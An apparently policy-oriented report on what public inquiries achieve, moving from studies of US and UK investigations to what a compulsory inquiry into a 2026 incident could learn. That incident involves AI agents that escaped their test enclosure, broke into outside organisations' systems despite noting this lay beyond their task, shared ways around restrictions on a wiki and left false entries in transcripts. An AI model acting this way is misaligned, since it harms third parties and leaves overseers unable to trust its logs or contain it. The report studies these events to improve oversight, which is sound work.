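*Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (Light, 2013) lists the 100 investigations of breakdowns in the federal government between 1945 and 2012 that Light judged most significant. He drew on scholarly research, press coverage, histories of the House and Senate, and committee records. He then searched the historical record for a response to each investigation, such as a new law, an executive order or a reform inside an agency, and scored the investigation's impact from one to four.

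| Impact | Investigations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal (4) | 16 | Watergate, Enron, 9/11 |
| A fair amount (3) | 24 | Tobacco, the Challenger accident, the 2008 financial collapse |
| Some (2) | 31 | Iran-Contra, the Gulf oil spill |
| Little or none (1) | 29 | Three Mile Island, mine safety |

Light also rated how well investigators did their work, using eleven attributes such as thoroughness, visibility and freedom to investigate. Three-quarters of the best-rated investigations had at least a fair amount of impact, and none of the worst-rated did.

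The strongest predictor of impact was durability, or whether the findings withstood attack and stayed relevant long enough for someone to act on them. Of the highly durable investigations, 43% had a great deal of impact, compared with none of the least durable. But the durability and impact scores overlap, which makes this comparison less informative than it looks. An investigation that leads to a law will seem durable in hindsight partly because of that law.

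Commissions did better than committees. A quarter of them had a great deal of impact, compared with 13% of the other investigations, though that difference rests on only about half a dozen commissions. Investigations of personal misconduct seldom achieved more than a resignation. It made little difference whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. According to Brookings' *How the House should investigate the Trump administration*, 21 of the 31 House investigations on Light's list had little or no impact.

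The scores are Light's own judgements of how much effect each investigation had, whether good or bad. He gave three points to the hunt for communists in government, partly because it arguably created lasting fear. He also chose cases for their significance, so his scores probably overstate the effect of an ordinary inquiry. Most of the cases concern failures of government, but the few investigations of private industry scored fairly well. Those into Enron and traffic safety scored four, and those into tobacco, drug makers and steroid abuse in baseball scored three.

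### Tama's national security commissions

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama (2011) examined all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary, purely advisory bodies with at least one member from outside government.

Tama measured a commission's influence by checking whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate the commission's impact on policy from one to five. The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

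Commissions had more influence when a crisis prompted them, when the executive branch rather than Congress created them, and when their mandate was fairly narrow. Tama argues that politicians feel little pressure to act until a disaster happens, and then they disagree on what to do. A proposal from respected members of both parties gives them something to agree on.

Governments also seem more likely to adopt a commission's recommendations when its members agree. In Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, Tama reports that about two-thirds of commissions are unanimous. Governments adopt about half of the most important recommendations from unanimous commissions and about a third from divided ones. But members probably find it easier to agree on proposals that Congress would have liked anyway, so unanimity may not explain the whole difference.

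*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) contains reviews of Tama's book and his reply. One reviewer, Loch Johnson, doubted the interview scores. He had worked for a commission on intelligence that scored 2.78. A commission on terrorism scored 3.08, even though the government adopted none of its main proposals over the next year and a half. Some scores came from as few as two interviews, and the median was six. Tama replied that officials would have taken behind-the-scenes changes into account. That is plausible, but two interviews are still not a good sample.

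The political scientist Amy Zegart had reached a gloomier conclusion than Tama after studying twelve commissions and task forces on intelligence and terrorism from the decade before the September 2001 attacks. Most of them called for similar reforms, but little happened. Tama attributes the disagreement partly to timing, since these bodies mostly worked without a crisis, and partly to different measures of success. Zegart asked whether agencies had carried out the recommendations, while Tama asked only whether the government had adopted them, because a commission usually disbands before anyone can implement its proposals. Tama's test is fair to the commissioners, but Zegart's is more useful for judging whether an inquiry made the public safer.

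### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 to explain the attacks of September 11, 2001, and recommend how to prevent future attacks. It had ten members, five from each party, and none could hold government office. They could issue a subpoena if the chair and vice chair agreed or if six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone.

According to Wright's *Investigating a Crisis*, the commission subpoenaed only three government bodies: the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City. All three handed over what the commission needed without a court case. Some of the recordings from the aviation agency and the military contradicted what officials had told the commission about the air defences that morning.

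The White House was more difficult, and for months it resisted showing the commission the president's daily intelligence briefings. In early 2004 it agreed to let a team of four read the items the commission requested. The team wrote a 7,000-word summary for the other commissioners, who also received the full text of an August 6, 2001, item on the threat of al-Qaeda attacks in the United States. Most commissioners therefore had to rely on their colleagues' account of some of the most important evidence.

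Lack of money also hampered the 9/11 Commission. Tim Roemer, who helped write the law that created the commission and then served on it, admits in Just Security's *Lessons from the 9/11 Commission* that he capped its budget far too low. The commissioners had to go back to Congress for more money and time.

The commission never received the videotapes the CIA made in 2002 of its interrogations of two al-Qaeda prisoners. The commission relied heavily on what prisoners had told interrogators and asked the CIA for relevant material, but the agency did not mention the tapes. CIA officers destroyed them in 2005, and the public found out in 2007. The commission's leaders, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, accused the CIA of obstructing their investigation. The agency replied that the commission had never asked for videotapes, but the commission had not known that any existed.

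All ten members signed the report, which came out in July 2004 and became a bestseller. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies and gave a permanent legal basis to a new centre for analysing terrorist threats. After the commission closed, its members raised private money and kept lobbying for the rest of their recommendations.

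The reform was weaker than the commission wanted. The Defense Department objected to a strong civilian intelligence chief, and Congress left the new director with limited power over budgets and staff. Zegart argues that the changes have not accomplished much, but Tama thinks the director has helped the agencies share information.

### Did the inquiry cause the reform?

A crisis severe enough to prompt an inquiry may also be severe enough to prompt reform without one. Legislators might have passed the same law even if no commission had sat.

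Simply comparing reform rates after crises with and without inquiries can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 severe crises and 100 mild ones. Reform follows 60% of the severe crises and 20% of the mild ones, whether or not there is an inquiry. But governments hold inquiries into 80 of the severe crises and only 20 of the mild ones.

| | Severe crises | Mild crises | Reforms per 100 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
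| With an inquiry | 80, of which 48 lead to reform | 20, of which 4 lead to reform | 52 |
| Without an inquiry | 20, of which 12 lead to reform | 80, of which 16 lead to reform | 28 |

In this example, reform is almost twice as common after an inquiry, even though inquiries have no effect. Tama's finding that commissions do best after a crisis would fit if they focused the pressure for reform, but also if the crisis itself caused most of the reform. Both scholars' lists contain only investigations, so neither can show what happens after similar crises that nobody investigates.

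The 9/11 case gives some idea of what better evidence of an inquiry's influence would look like. Proposals for a director of national intelligence date back at least to 1971. The House and Senate intelligence committees jointly investigated the attacks in 2002 and recommended creating the post, but some members dissented harshly and the proposals attracted little public support. After the 9/11 Commission unanimously made a similar proposal, the law creating the post took five months. Both inquiries followed the same crisis and proposed the same main idea, so the commission probably made a real difference.

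But the commission also reported in the middle of a close presidential election, when both candidates wanted to look strong on terrorism. Duck of Minerva's *Too Soon for a Coronavirus Commission* argues that the commission could not have forced the changes by itself. The largest reorganisation after the attacks owed nothing to it, since President Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security two days before he signed the one creating the commission. An earlier commission had proposed a similar department eight months before the attacks, but Congress took up the idea only after them. Anyone who looked for results within a few months of that earlier report would have missed them.

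Other kinds of evidence can separate the effect of an inquiry from the effect of a crisis:

- **Earlier drafts.** If ministers or legislators had already written the main provisions, the inquiry can at most have helped them pass. This applies to Dodd-Frank and to Britain's Online Safety Act.
- **A provision that matches a new finding.** The rule that aircraft makers must disclose safety-critical information is a good example, because the House committee had made Boeing's unreported test public.
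- **Someone who used the evidence.** Lawyers reopened the Robodebt settlement with documents that the royal commission had obtained.
- **Similar crises without an inquiry.** Researchers could compare disasters of about the same severity in places where ministers agreed to an inquiry and where they refused. Such pairs are hard to find, and the refusals may have had political causes that also blocked reform.

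By these tests, Light probably gives the tobacco hearings too much credit. He says his reading of the legislative history confirms Henry Waxman's account that the hearings led to the state lawsuits and eventually to the 2009 law. But lawyers were already planning the first of those lawsuits.

### What Britain's inquiries cost and who follows them up

The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, studied 26 inquiries that the UK government had set up and concluded since 2005. Its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) found that they cost at least £239 million in total and took 40 months on average. They cost this much partly because they were thorough. In a smaller sample, the typical inquiry heard 200 witnesses and considered more than 52,000 documents, while none of the parliamentary committee inquiries examined for comparison heard more than 31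 witnesses or considered more than 218 documents.

The average cost of public inquiries rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the following decade, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report for the Institute for Government think tank. A few very large inquiries probably account for much of the increase. The Covid-19 inquiry had already cost over £192 million, and the government had spent another £100 million responding to it.

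The National Audit Office examined the government's response to 620 recommendations from eight inquiries. The government accepted 45% outright and another 33% in part or in principle. It explicitly rejected only 7% and gave no clear answer on the rest. Nobody in government or Parliament was responsible for checking whether departments did what they had agreed to do.

A recommendation's acceptance is a poor guide to whether it will be carried out. McKee and colleagues cite a review by the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is investigating the hospital that employed a nurse convicted of murdering babies. The review covered 29 inquiries since 1994 and found that only 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations had been adopted. The auditors' sample covered different inquiries, so the gap between the figures is only a rough measure of how many accepted recommendations were not carried out.

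Parliamentary select committees had followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990, according to *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, which summarised the Institute for Government's 2017 research. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called it "inexcusable" that governments often fail to carry out recommendations they have accepted, as Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries under scrutiny* reports. The committee thought the deaths investigated by the Mid Staffordshire hospital inquiry might not have happened if the health service had acted on a 2001 report about children's heart surgery in Bristol.

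The government has made modest changes. It updated the ministerial code so that ministers must contact the Cabinet Office when considering an inquiry. It also set up a web page to record progress on recommendations, as the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry had asked, but in December 2025 the page had no complete list of past recommendations and tracked progress for only four inquiries. The government's earlier record gives little reason for optimism, because the National Audit Office found in 2018 that it had kept none of the promises it had made since 2014 to improve how inquiries work.

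### The Hillsborough Law

In 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 people. Police officers lied about what happened and changed witness statements. The victims' families took decades to establish the truth, and they campaigned for a law requiring officials to be honest with investigators.

The result was the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law. McKee and colleagues describe it as it stood in December 2025, when it was still going through Parliament. It would require public bodies and officials to act with candour at all times and to assist inquiries and inquests. Officials who intentionally withheld information about failures could face criminal charges.

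The Inquiries Act already makes it a crime to hide evidence from a statutory inquiry. The bill would also require officials to volunteer what they know, even to investigations that have no power to compel them. Under such a rule, an agency in the CIA's position could not defend itself by saying that nobody had asked for the tapes. If the law works, fewer families may need a full inquiry.

The duty would fall on public officials, so it would help inquiries into government software like Robodebt more than inquiries into AI companies.

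### The cases compared

| Inquiry | Power to compel | Main source of new documents | Time taken | Institutional change | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecora, Wall Street | Subpoena | Banks' own files | 27 months, 17 under Pecora | Securities laws of 1933 and 1934 | Learned little in its first eleven months |
| Waxman, tobacco | Subpoena | Leaked papers and former employees | Under a year | Indirect, through lawsuits and a 2009 law | Ended when the House changed hands |
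| 9/11 Commission | Subpoena | Government agencies | 20 months | Intelligence law of 2004 | Never learned of the CIA's tapes |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Subpoena, with support from both parties | Banks, mostly without a subpoena | 18 months | Very little | Reported after the law, and split by party |
| Senate, Backpage | Subpoena and court order | The company | 21 months | Closure of the site's adult section; partly, a 2018 law | Waited fourteen months for the main documents |
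| House, Boeing | Subpoena, held in reserve | The company | 18 months | Certification law of 2020 | Changed little in Boeing's factories |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft | None | Company briefings and written answers | About 7 months | Stronger security programme at Microsoft | Obtained few internal records of decisions |
| Commons committee, Facebook | A summons with little behind it | Another company's lawsuit | About 18 months | Some influence on later policy | Could not make Zuckerberg appear |
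| House, antitrust | Subpoena, unused against the companies | The companies | 16 months | Minor changes to merger fees and state lawsuits | Split by party over remedies |
| Horizon | None at first, then statutory | Post Office and Fujitsu | Over six years, unfinished | Better compensation | Late documents and a late report |
| Robodebt | Royal commission | Government legal advice and cabinet papers | 11 months | More compensation and new rules for budget proposals | No law yet on automated decisions |
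| Dutch childcare benefits, 2020 | Testimony under oath | Tax authority and officials | Under a year | Government resigned | Left the wider causes to a later inquiry |

Formal power does not explain why some inquiries succeeded and others failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could issue subpoenas but changed very little, while the Cyber Safety Review Board could not and probably improved Microsoft's security. The Pecora and DeFazio inquiries and the 9/11 Commission did the most to shape legislation, and all three put evidence or proposals before legislators who were ready to act. But twelve cases are too few to prove a rule, and most were included because they were important.

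### Recurring failures

**Terms of reference can leave out the main question.** The first Horizon inquiry could not examine the Post Office's prosecutions. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 studies, some of which describe governments using narrow terms of reference to limit what an inquiry can find.

Very broad terms of reference also cause problems. The Covid-19 inquiry's terms have 37 sub-clauses under the first aim alone, and its final report will not appear before 2027. A Canadian inquiry into contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, avoided both problems by dividing its work in two. It first established what had happened and who was to blame, and then considered how to protect the province's water. An inquiry into an AI incident could do the same, so that arguments over future regulation would not delay its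 findings about what happened.

Backpage, Goldman Sachs and the Post Office each used up months of an inquiry's time by refusing to hand over evidence or delivering it late. Public bodies can be just as slow. Britain's inquiry into undercover policing began in July 2015 but did not hold its first public hearing until November 2020, partly because of a dispute with the Metropolitan Police over what to disclose.

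Ministers sometimes set up an inquiry without legal powers in the hope of a quicker result. Paul Scully, the minister responsible for the Horizon inquiry, said he had wanted it to be non-statutory "purely and simply for speed". It became statutory within a year, and at least three other British inquiries have made the same change, with delays each time. But an inquiry without powers can work well if the people with the evidence want to help. The 2004 Bichard Inquiry examined failures of vetting and police record-keeping before two schoolgirls were murdered. It took eight months and led to major changes.

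**Inquiries can receive more documents than they can search.** Goldman's five terabytes are the extreme case, but this can happen even when documents are handed over in good faith. The Robodebt commission received about eighteen times as many documents as the average inquiry in the National Audit Office's sample. McKee and colleagues suggest using AI to review the material, which British inquiries had not yet done.

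The financial crisis commissioners and the House antitrust subcommittee both split along party lines over what their evidence meant. Light found that bipartisan investigations were more likely to have a high impact but tended to attract less public attention, and he advises investigators who want durable findings not to prioritize bipartisanship. A chair therefore has some reason to publish an awkward document that the other party would prefer to leave out. It matters more that both parties' staff can see the same records, so that they at least argue from the same facts.

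**Some reports arrive after the decision.** The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report did so because of its deadline, but more often the writing takes too long. In the National Audit Office's sample, inquiries spent 45% of their time producing the report and 40% holding hearings. The Grenfell inquiry lasted seven years, during which Britain had five prime ministers and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state. Few of the people who had promised to act on the report were still in office to do so. The inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing published its report in stages. This gets some findings out sooner, but early volumes may need correcting when new evidence appears.

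Most inquiries cease to exist once they report, which can leave nobody to track their recommendations. Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the inquiry into infected blood, kept it open after reporting to monitor the government's response. He could do so only because his terms of reference covered how well the government responded. A permanent body such as the National Transportation Safety Board can keep tracking its recommendations after it reports.

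**Inquiries that postpone action.** Barack Obama once called setting up a commission "the oldest Washington stunt in the book", according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. Goodwin and colleagues found this suspicion in much of the literature, which suggests that an inquiry lets a government look busy and that, by the time it reports, others may have dealt with the problem or people may have forgotten it. The motive is hard to prove because no minister will admit to it. Some researchers also doubt that the tactic works, because public hearings can keep an embarrassing subject in the news for years. Legislators can also act without waiting for an inquiry to report, as Congress did with Dodd-Frank.

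## What a compulsory inquiry into an AI incident could obtain: a worked example

Suppose a congressional committee opens a full investigation of the Hugging Face incident in early 2027. It can subpoena any record or witness in the United States, and its chair is willing to enforce the subpoenas. The table covers the matters that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed, and one that nobody has tested. Some entries are guesses, because outsiders do not know how the companies keep their records.

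| Undisclosed matter | Record or witness | Who holds it | Power needed | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team that saw the message board in May told others | Chat messages and tickets; team members | OpenAI | Subpoena for records, then testimony | Perhaps nobody wrote it down |
| What on-call staff knew on June 27 | The alert and incident ticket; staff on duty | OpenAI | Subpoena for records, then testimony | Fading memories |
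| Who approved restarting the tests on July 7 | Approval records; security and research managers | OpenAI | Subpoena for records, then testimony | Perhaps no single person approved it |
| The full prompt | Test configuration files | OpenAI | Subpoena for records | Trade secret claims, which are weak against Congress |
| How OpenAI trained the main model | Training logs, tasks and scores | OpenAI | Subpoena, plus technical staff | Trade secrets and sheer volume |
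| What agents did in May, in June and on July 19 | Transcripts and saved server storage | OpenAI | Subpoena, plus technical staff | Gaps and false entries |
| The identity of "Organization 1" | Account and access logs | OpenAI and Organization 1 | Subpoenas to both | A victim's wish to stay anonymous |
| What CrowdStrike and the outside lawyers concluded | Written findings | CrowdStrike and the law firm | Congressional subpoena | Lawyer-client privilege |
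| Any summaries of internal risk sent to California | The summaries | OpenAI and the state | Subpoena to OpenAI | State confidentiality rules, if the committee asks the state |
| The examples Anthropic withheld | The unredacted risk report | Anthropic and METR | Subpoena for records | Security-sensitive details |
| How many of the incidents reported in September hurt outsiders | Incident databases; victims' server logs | The companies and the victims | Subpoena, plus technical staff | No common scale of severity |
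| Whether the main model would do worse things in other settings | None yet | OpenAI has the model | Power to test the model | Congress has no such power |

The questions about people's decisions would take the least work to answer, since they probably depend on a few hundred messages and a dozen witnesses. OpenAI reported that teams across the company regularly briefed its leadership during the response, and that an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee reviewed the investigation. The papers for those briefings and reviews would be a good first request, since they are likely to be short, dated and written for the people in charge. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that review may examine its managers' decisions in more depth than its technical report did.

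The hacking test comes with standard prompt templates that a company can use unchanged, as Forlini noted, so an inquiry might find that the missing prompt was ordinary. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it.

### How long the reading would take

One person reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files from July at one minute each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. A team of ten could finish in three weeks, which a well-staffed committee could manage. However, about 6,000 of the items are files, and some would take longer than a minute to read.

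The transcripts are far longer. Many of the 1,300 that the outside reviewers received ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, the set contains about 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or more than 60 working years, to read it all. Software could in principle process the set in about seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed OpenAI allowed the reviewers.

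The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues said that the job would have been "completely infeasible" without them in the time available. But the reviewers' agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They also made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers had trouble checking.

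Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, said they also had no way to rule out that the model had deceived them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Her colleague Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". One of the investigators wrote in a post archived by The Code that they saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage but expected this kind of work to get harder.

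A public inquiry could reduce the doubt in several ways:

- It could use a model from a different developer, or two models, and look into the cases where they disagree. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would let the inquiry keep OpenAI's records on its own computers.
- Its staff could plant known examples of deception among the transcripts and count how many the software finds. If it misses 5 out of 50, it is probably missing at least a tenth of the real ones, since real deception may be harder to spot.
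- People could read a random sample in full. At about 100 hours per transcript, 20 of them would take one reader a year, so the sample would have to be small.

### Withheld, unanalysed and unmeasured information

The gaps in the public record have different causes, and a subpoena does not help equally with all of them.

**Withheld information** is known to somebody at the company. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems it should leave alone. OpenAI reported that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, but it published only the ratio, not the rates. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave a serious problem in a product with many millions of users, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.001% would be less alarming. OpenAI must have both rates, and a subpoena would be enough to get them.

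**Unanalysed information** exists in a record that nobody has studied properly. When OpenAI took its damaged package service offline on July 5, it preserved the storage, which should contain much of what agents wrote to each other in May and June. No outsider has published a study of it. OpenAI has searched millions of past training and test runs for misconduct, but it looked for the kinds of behaviour it already knew about from July. A committee could subpoena the storage, but without engineers it would have a large archive and no findings, much as the financial crisis commissioners did with Goldman's five terabytes.

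**Unmeasured information** does not exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether the agents would have attacked a hospital's servers if the servers had held the clues they wanted. The transcripts contain hints, since the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined in anyway. But the only way to find out is to test the model in that situation.

Information can move from one category to another. OpenAI's hundredfold figure was unmeasured until its staff built the test, so if an investigator had demanded it on July 21, the company could truthfully have said it had no such figure. Outsiders also can't always tell which category something is in. If OpenAI has already studied the July 19 transcripts in detail, its conclusions are withheld, and a committee that asked only for the raw files would repeat that work. The committee should ask for any existing analysis first.

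### Can an inquiry order new experiments?

A congressional subpoena can demand records and testimony that already exist, but it can't make a company do new research. The Federal Trade Commission can go slightly further by ordering written answers to specific questions, which may require a company to produce figures it has never compiled. In a lawsuit, federal rules let one side ask to inspect and test things the other side holds. British inquiries have a similar power to inspect and test "any other thing", and the National Transportation Safety Board can test aircraft parts. No court seems to have decided whether any of these powers covers an AI model.

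The model that led the attack still existed in August, although OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access. A committee should first order OpenAI to keep the model, since staff might otherwise delete it for good security reasons.

Investigators with access could rerun the July test, changing one thing at a time. They could remove the impossible tasks, take away the message board, or tell the agents that the target belongs to a hospital. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. That suggests impossible tasks were an important cause, but only a rerun without them could show how much of the behaviour would remain.

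Investigators would need many runs, because the same model behaves differently each time. If it does something once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They would also need a much more secure enclosure than the one these agents escaped from.

### Missing and unreliable logs

Parts of the record are already damaged. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which wiped their recent activity from the transcripts. The transcripts also lack the exact time of each action, and OpenAI told the reviewers that it could not reconstruct the times for all the transcripts in the time available. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained much deeper control of the system that ran it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out.

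OpenAI's response may also have destroyed some evidence. Within days, its staff had wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had broken into, and had begun rebuilding the whole cluster. Any security team would want to do this quickly, but an investigator would ask whether the staff copied the machines first.

Two of the published accounts also appear to conflict. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log. An engineer could probably clear this up with brief testimony.

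The best way to check an unreliable log is to compare it with one that somebody else kept. Hugging Face, the cloud company Modal and the owner of the package software all have their own records of July, and the agents had no access to some of those records. Outsiders' records can also reveal incidents that a developer missed. The Next Web reported that agents had edited a German wiki to share ways around their restrictions, and that public server logs linked much of the traffic to Microsoft Azure, the cloud service OpenAI relies on. Anyone can rent space on Azure, so this only suggests a connection to OpenAI, which the company's own records for the same hours could confirm or rule out.

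### Security, foreign developers and speed

The transcripts contain working methods for breaking into real systems, and some contain passwords. Publishing them carelessly could make the next attack easier. But most of what the public needs to know concerns dates, warnings and decisions, which a report can cover without any code. The methods also become less sensitive once the software's owner has fixed the flaw. The greater risk is that the company cites security to withhold embarrassing material. An inquiry should therefore see everything and, after hearing from independent security experts, decide for itself what to leave out of its report.

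Foreign developers are harder to compel. An American committee can reach OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no practical way to make a Chinese developer cooperate. Other countries have the same trouble with American companies. A royal commission into the breach of the Australian government website could get the website's logs and question OpenAI's local staff, but could not make engineers in San Francisco testify.

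Governments have more leverage when a company wants to sell to their citizens. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators demand documents about the large general-purpose models sold there and evaluate the models themselves. Those powers might not help with a research prototype that never went on sale.

Models also change faster than inquiries report. An inquiry that began in January 2027 and took 20 months, as the 9/11 Commission did, would finish in September 2028, when the July models would be more than two years old. Details of the test environment would have lost most of their value by then. Cotra thinks fixing such environments is a "losing battle" in any case, because the agents keep getting better at finding holes. Findings about why agents cheat, or why a warning failed to reach the right manager, should stay useful for longer.

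An inquiry can also publish in stages. The National Transportation Safety Board usually issues a short preliminary report, with facts but no conclusions, about a month after a crash. An AI inquiry could aim to publish a similar report once it has the records.

### Do subpoenas make people write less down?

Employees who expect a subpoena may stop putting awkward things in writing, which would leave the next investigator with less to find. The evidence for this consists of individual cases. For example, a Philip Morris official planned to destroy letters after acting on them, and a Post Office manager argued against a review because the company would have to disclose it.

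Google is probably the clearest recent example. In 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory matters, it set employees' chats to "off the record" by default, which deleted them after a day, and it kept that default until 2023. In the federal antitrust case over Google Search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. He still found enough evidence in the surviving documents and testimony to rule that Google had an illegal monopoly.

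Nobody knows how much evidence investigators lose to these habits, because unwritten messages leave no record. The effect of congressional subpoenas is also hard to separate from the fear of private lawsuits, which would exist even if Congress stopped issuing subpoenas.

AI companies are less able than Google was to avoid creating written records, at least about their models. Agents produce transcripts automatically, and developers need them for training and to catch misbehaviour. A company that stopped keeping them would lose one of its main safety tools. Since July, OpenAI has been expanding its monitoring of what agents write as they reason, so it should have more of these records in future.

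The records of human decisions are more vulnerable. A manager can approve a test by phone, and a team can raise a concern in a meeting without minutes. If subpoenas become routine, some decisions and concerns will probably go unrecorded. That is a poor reason not to use subpoenas, because a candid memo does little for accountability if no outsider ever sees it. A better response is to require a written record of the few decisions that matter most, such as restarting a test after a security alert.

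### How the proposed remedies compare

| Proposal | Withheld | Unanalysed | Unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's independent investigations | Only what the company agrees to share | Yes | Yes, if the company lets investigators run the model |
| A permanent incident board | Yes, if it has subpoena power | Yes | Yes, if the law lets it test models |
| The SAFE AI Act's evaluators | Probably for the government, less certainly for the public | Yes | Yes |
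| Record-keeping duties | Preserves it for a later demand | Preserves it for a later demand | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Sometimes, by pointing to the right files | No, though staff can reveal that a company refused to run a test |

METR published its proposal on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR thinks investigators would need. They would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough study, the company would retrain a model with parts of the data removed and check whether the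 behaviour disappears. This work could take weeks or months, though a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

The August review was much smaller, and METR said so explicitly beforehand, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The full version would be the best of these proposals for obtaining information that nobody has measured yet. But it would focus on why the agents misbehaved, with little attention to which managers knew what, and a company could still refuse to take part.

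A permanent incident board could deal with both. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and the idea has attracted more interest since July. The board would have engineers on staff before an incident, so it could start on the transcripts in the first week. Congress would have to create it by statute, because otherwise a president could dismiss it as easily as the cyber board that investigated Microsoft.

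The board would also need a rule for choosing cases. METR had documented 44 incidents at four companies by May 2026, and the September reports referred to tens of thousands. One workable rule would be to investigate whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident, which California's reporting law did not. The board would probably have to hire many of its experts from the companies it investigates, and might struggle to match their pay.

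The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put someone inside the company before anything goes wrong. Its sponsors, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19. The outline includes incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

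By early December there was a discussion draft, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists among three serious bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test a model while it is still in use and read its transcripts before anyone deletes them. Unlike the METR staff at Anthropic, these evaluators would answer to the government.

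The public might not learn much directly from evaluators, who will handle trade secrets every day and have to keep most of what they see confidential, as bank examiners do. The draft would also make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to others. This could matter more for disclosure, because victims would have a stronger claim to take to court and could demand records through discovery. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before mid-2028.

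The White House has acted sooner, with its SI Force giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by the company may see a lot, but has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with its client. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

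The other proposals depend on record-keeping rules, though these would reveal nothing by themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain agents' activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agents used, and make these available to investigators on request. The events of July suggest that developers should also record the exact time of each action, store the log where agents cannot alter it, and keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident. Storage space is a weak reason not to keep the logs, since the text of all 1,300 transcripts, at two million tokens each, would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

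Whistleblowers can reveal things that investigators have not thought to request. They exposed Boeing's survey of employees under pressure and Facebook's research on teenagers. An AI company's employee could report that managers had turned down a proposed test, and investigators would then at least know what to measure.

California's Senate Bill 53 already protects some of these people. It bars developers from punishing staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the message board in May while fixing a server might not have been covered.
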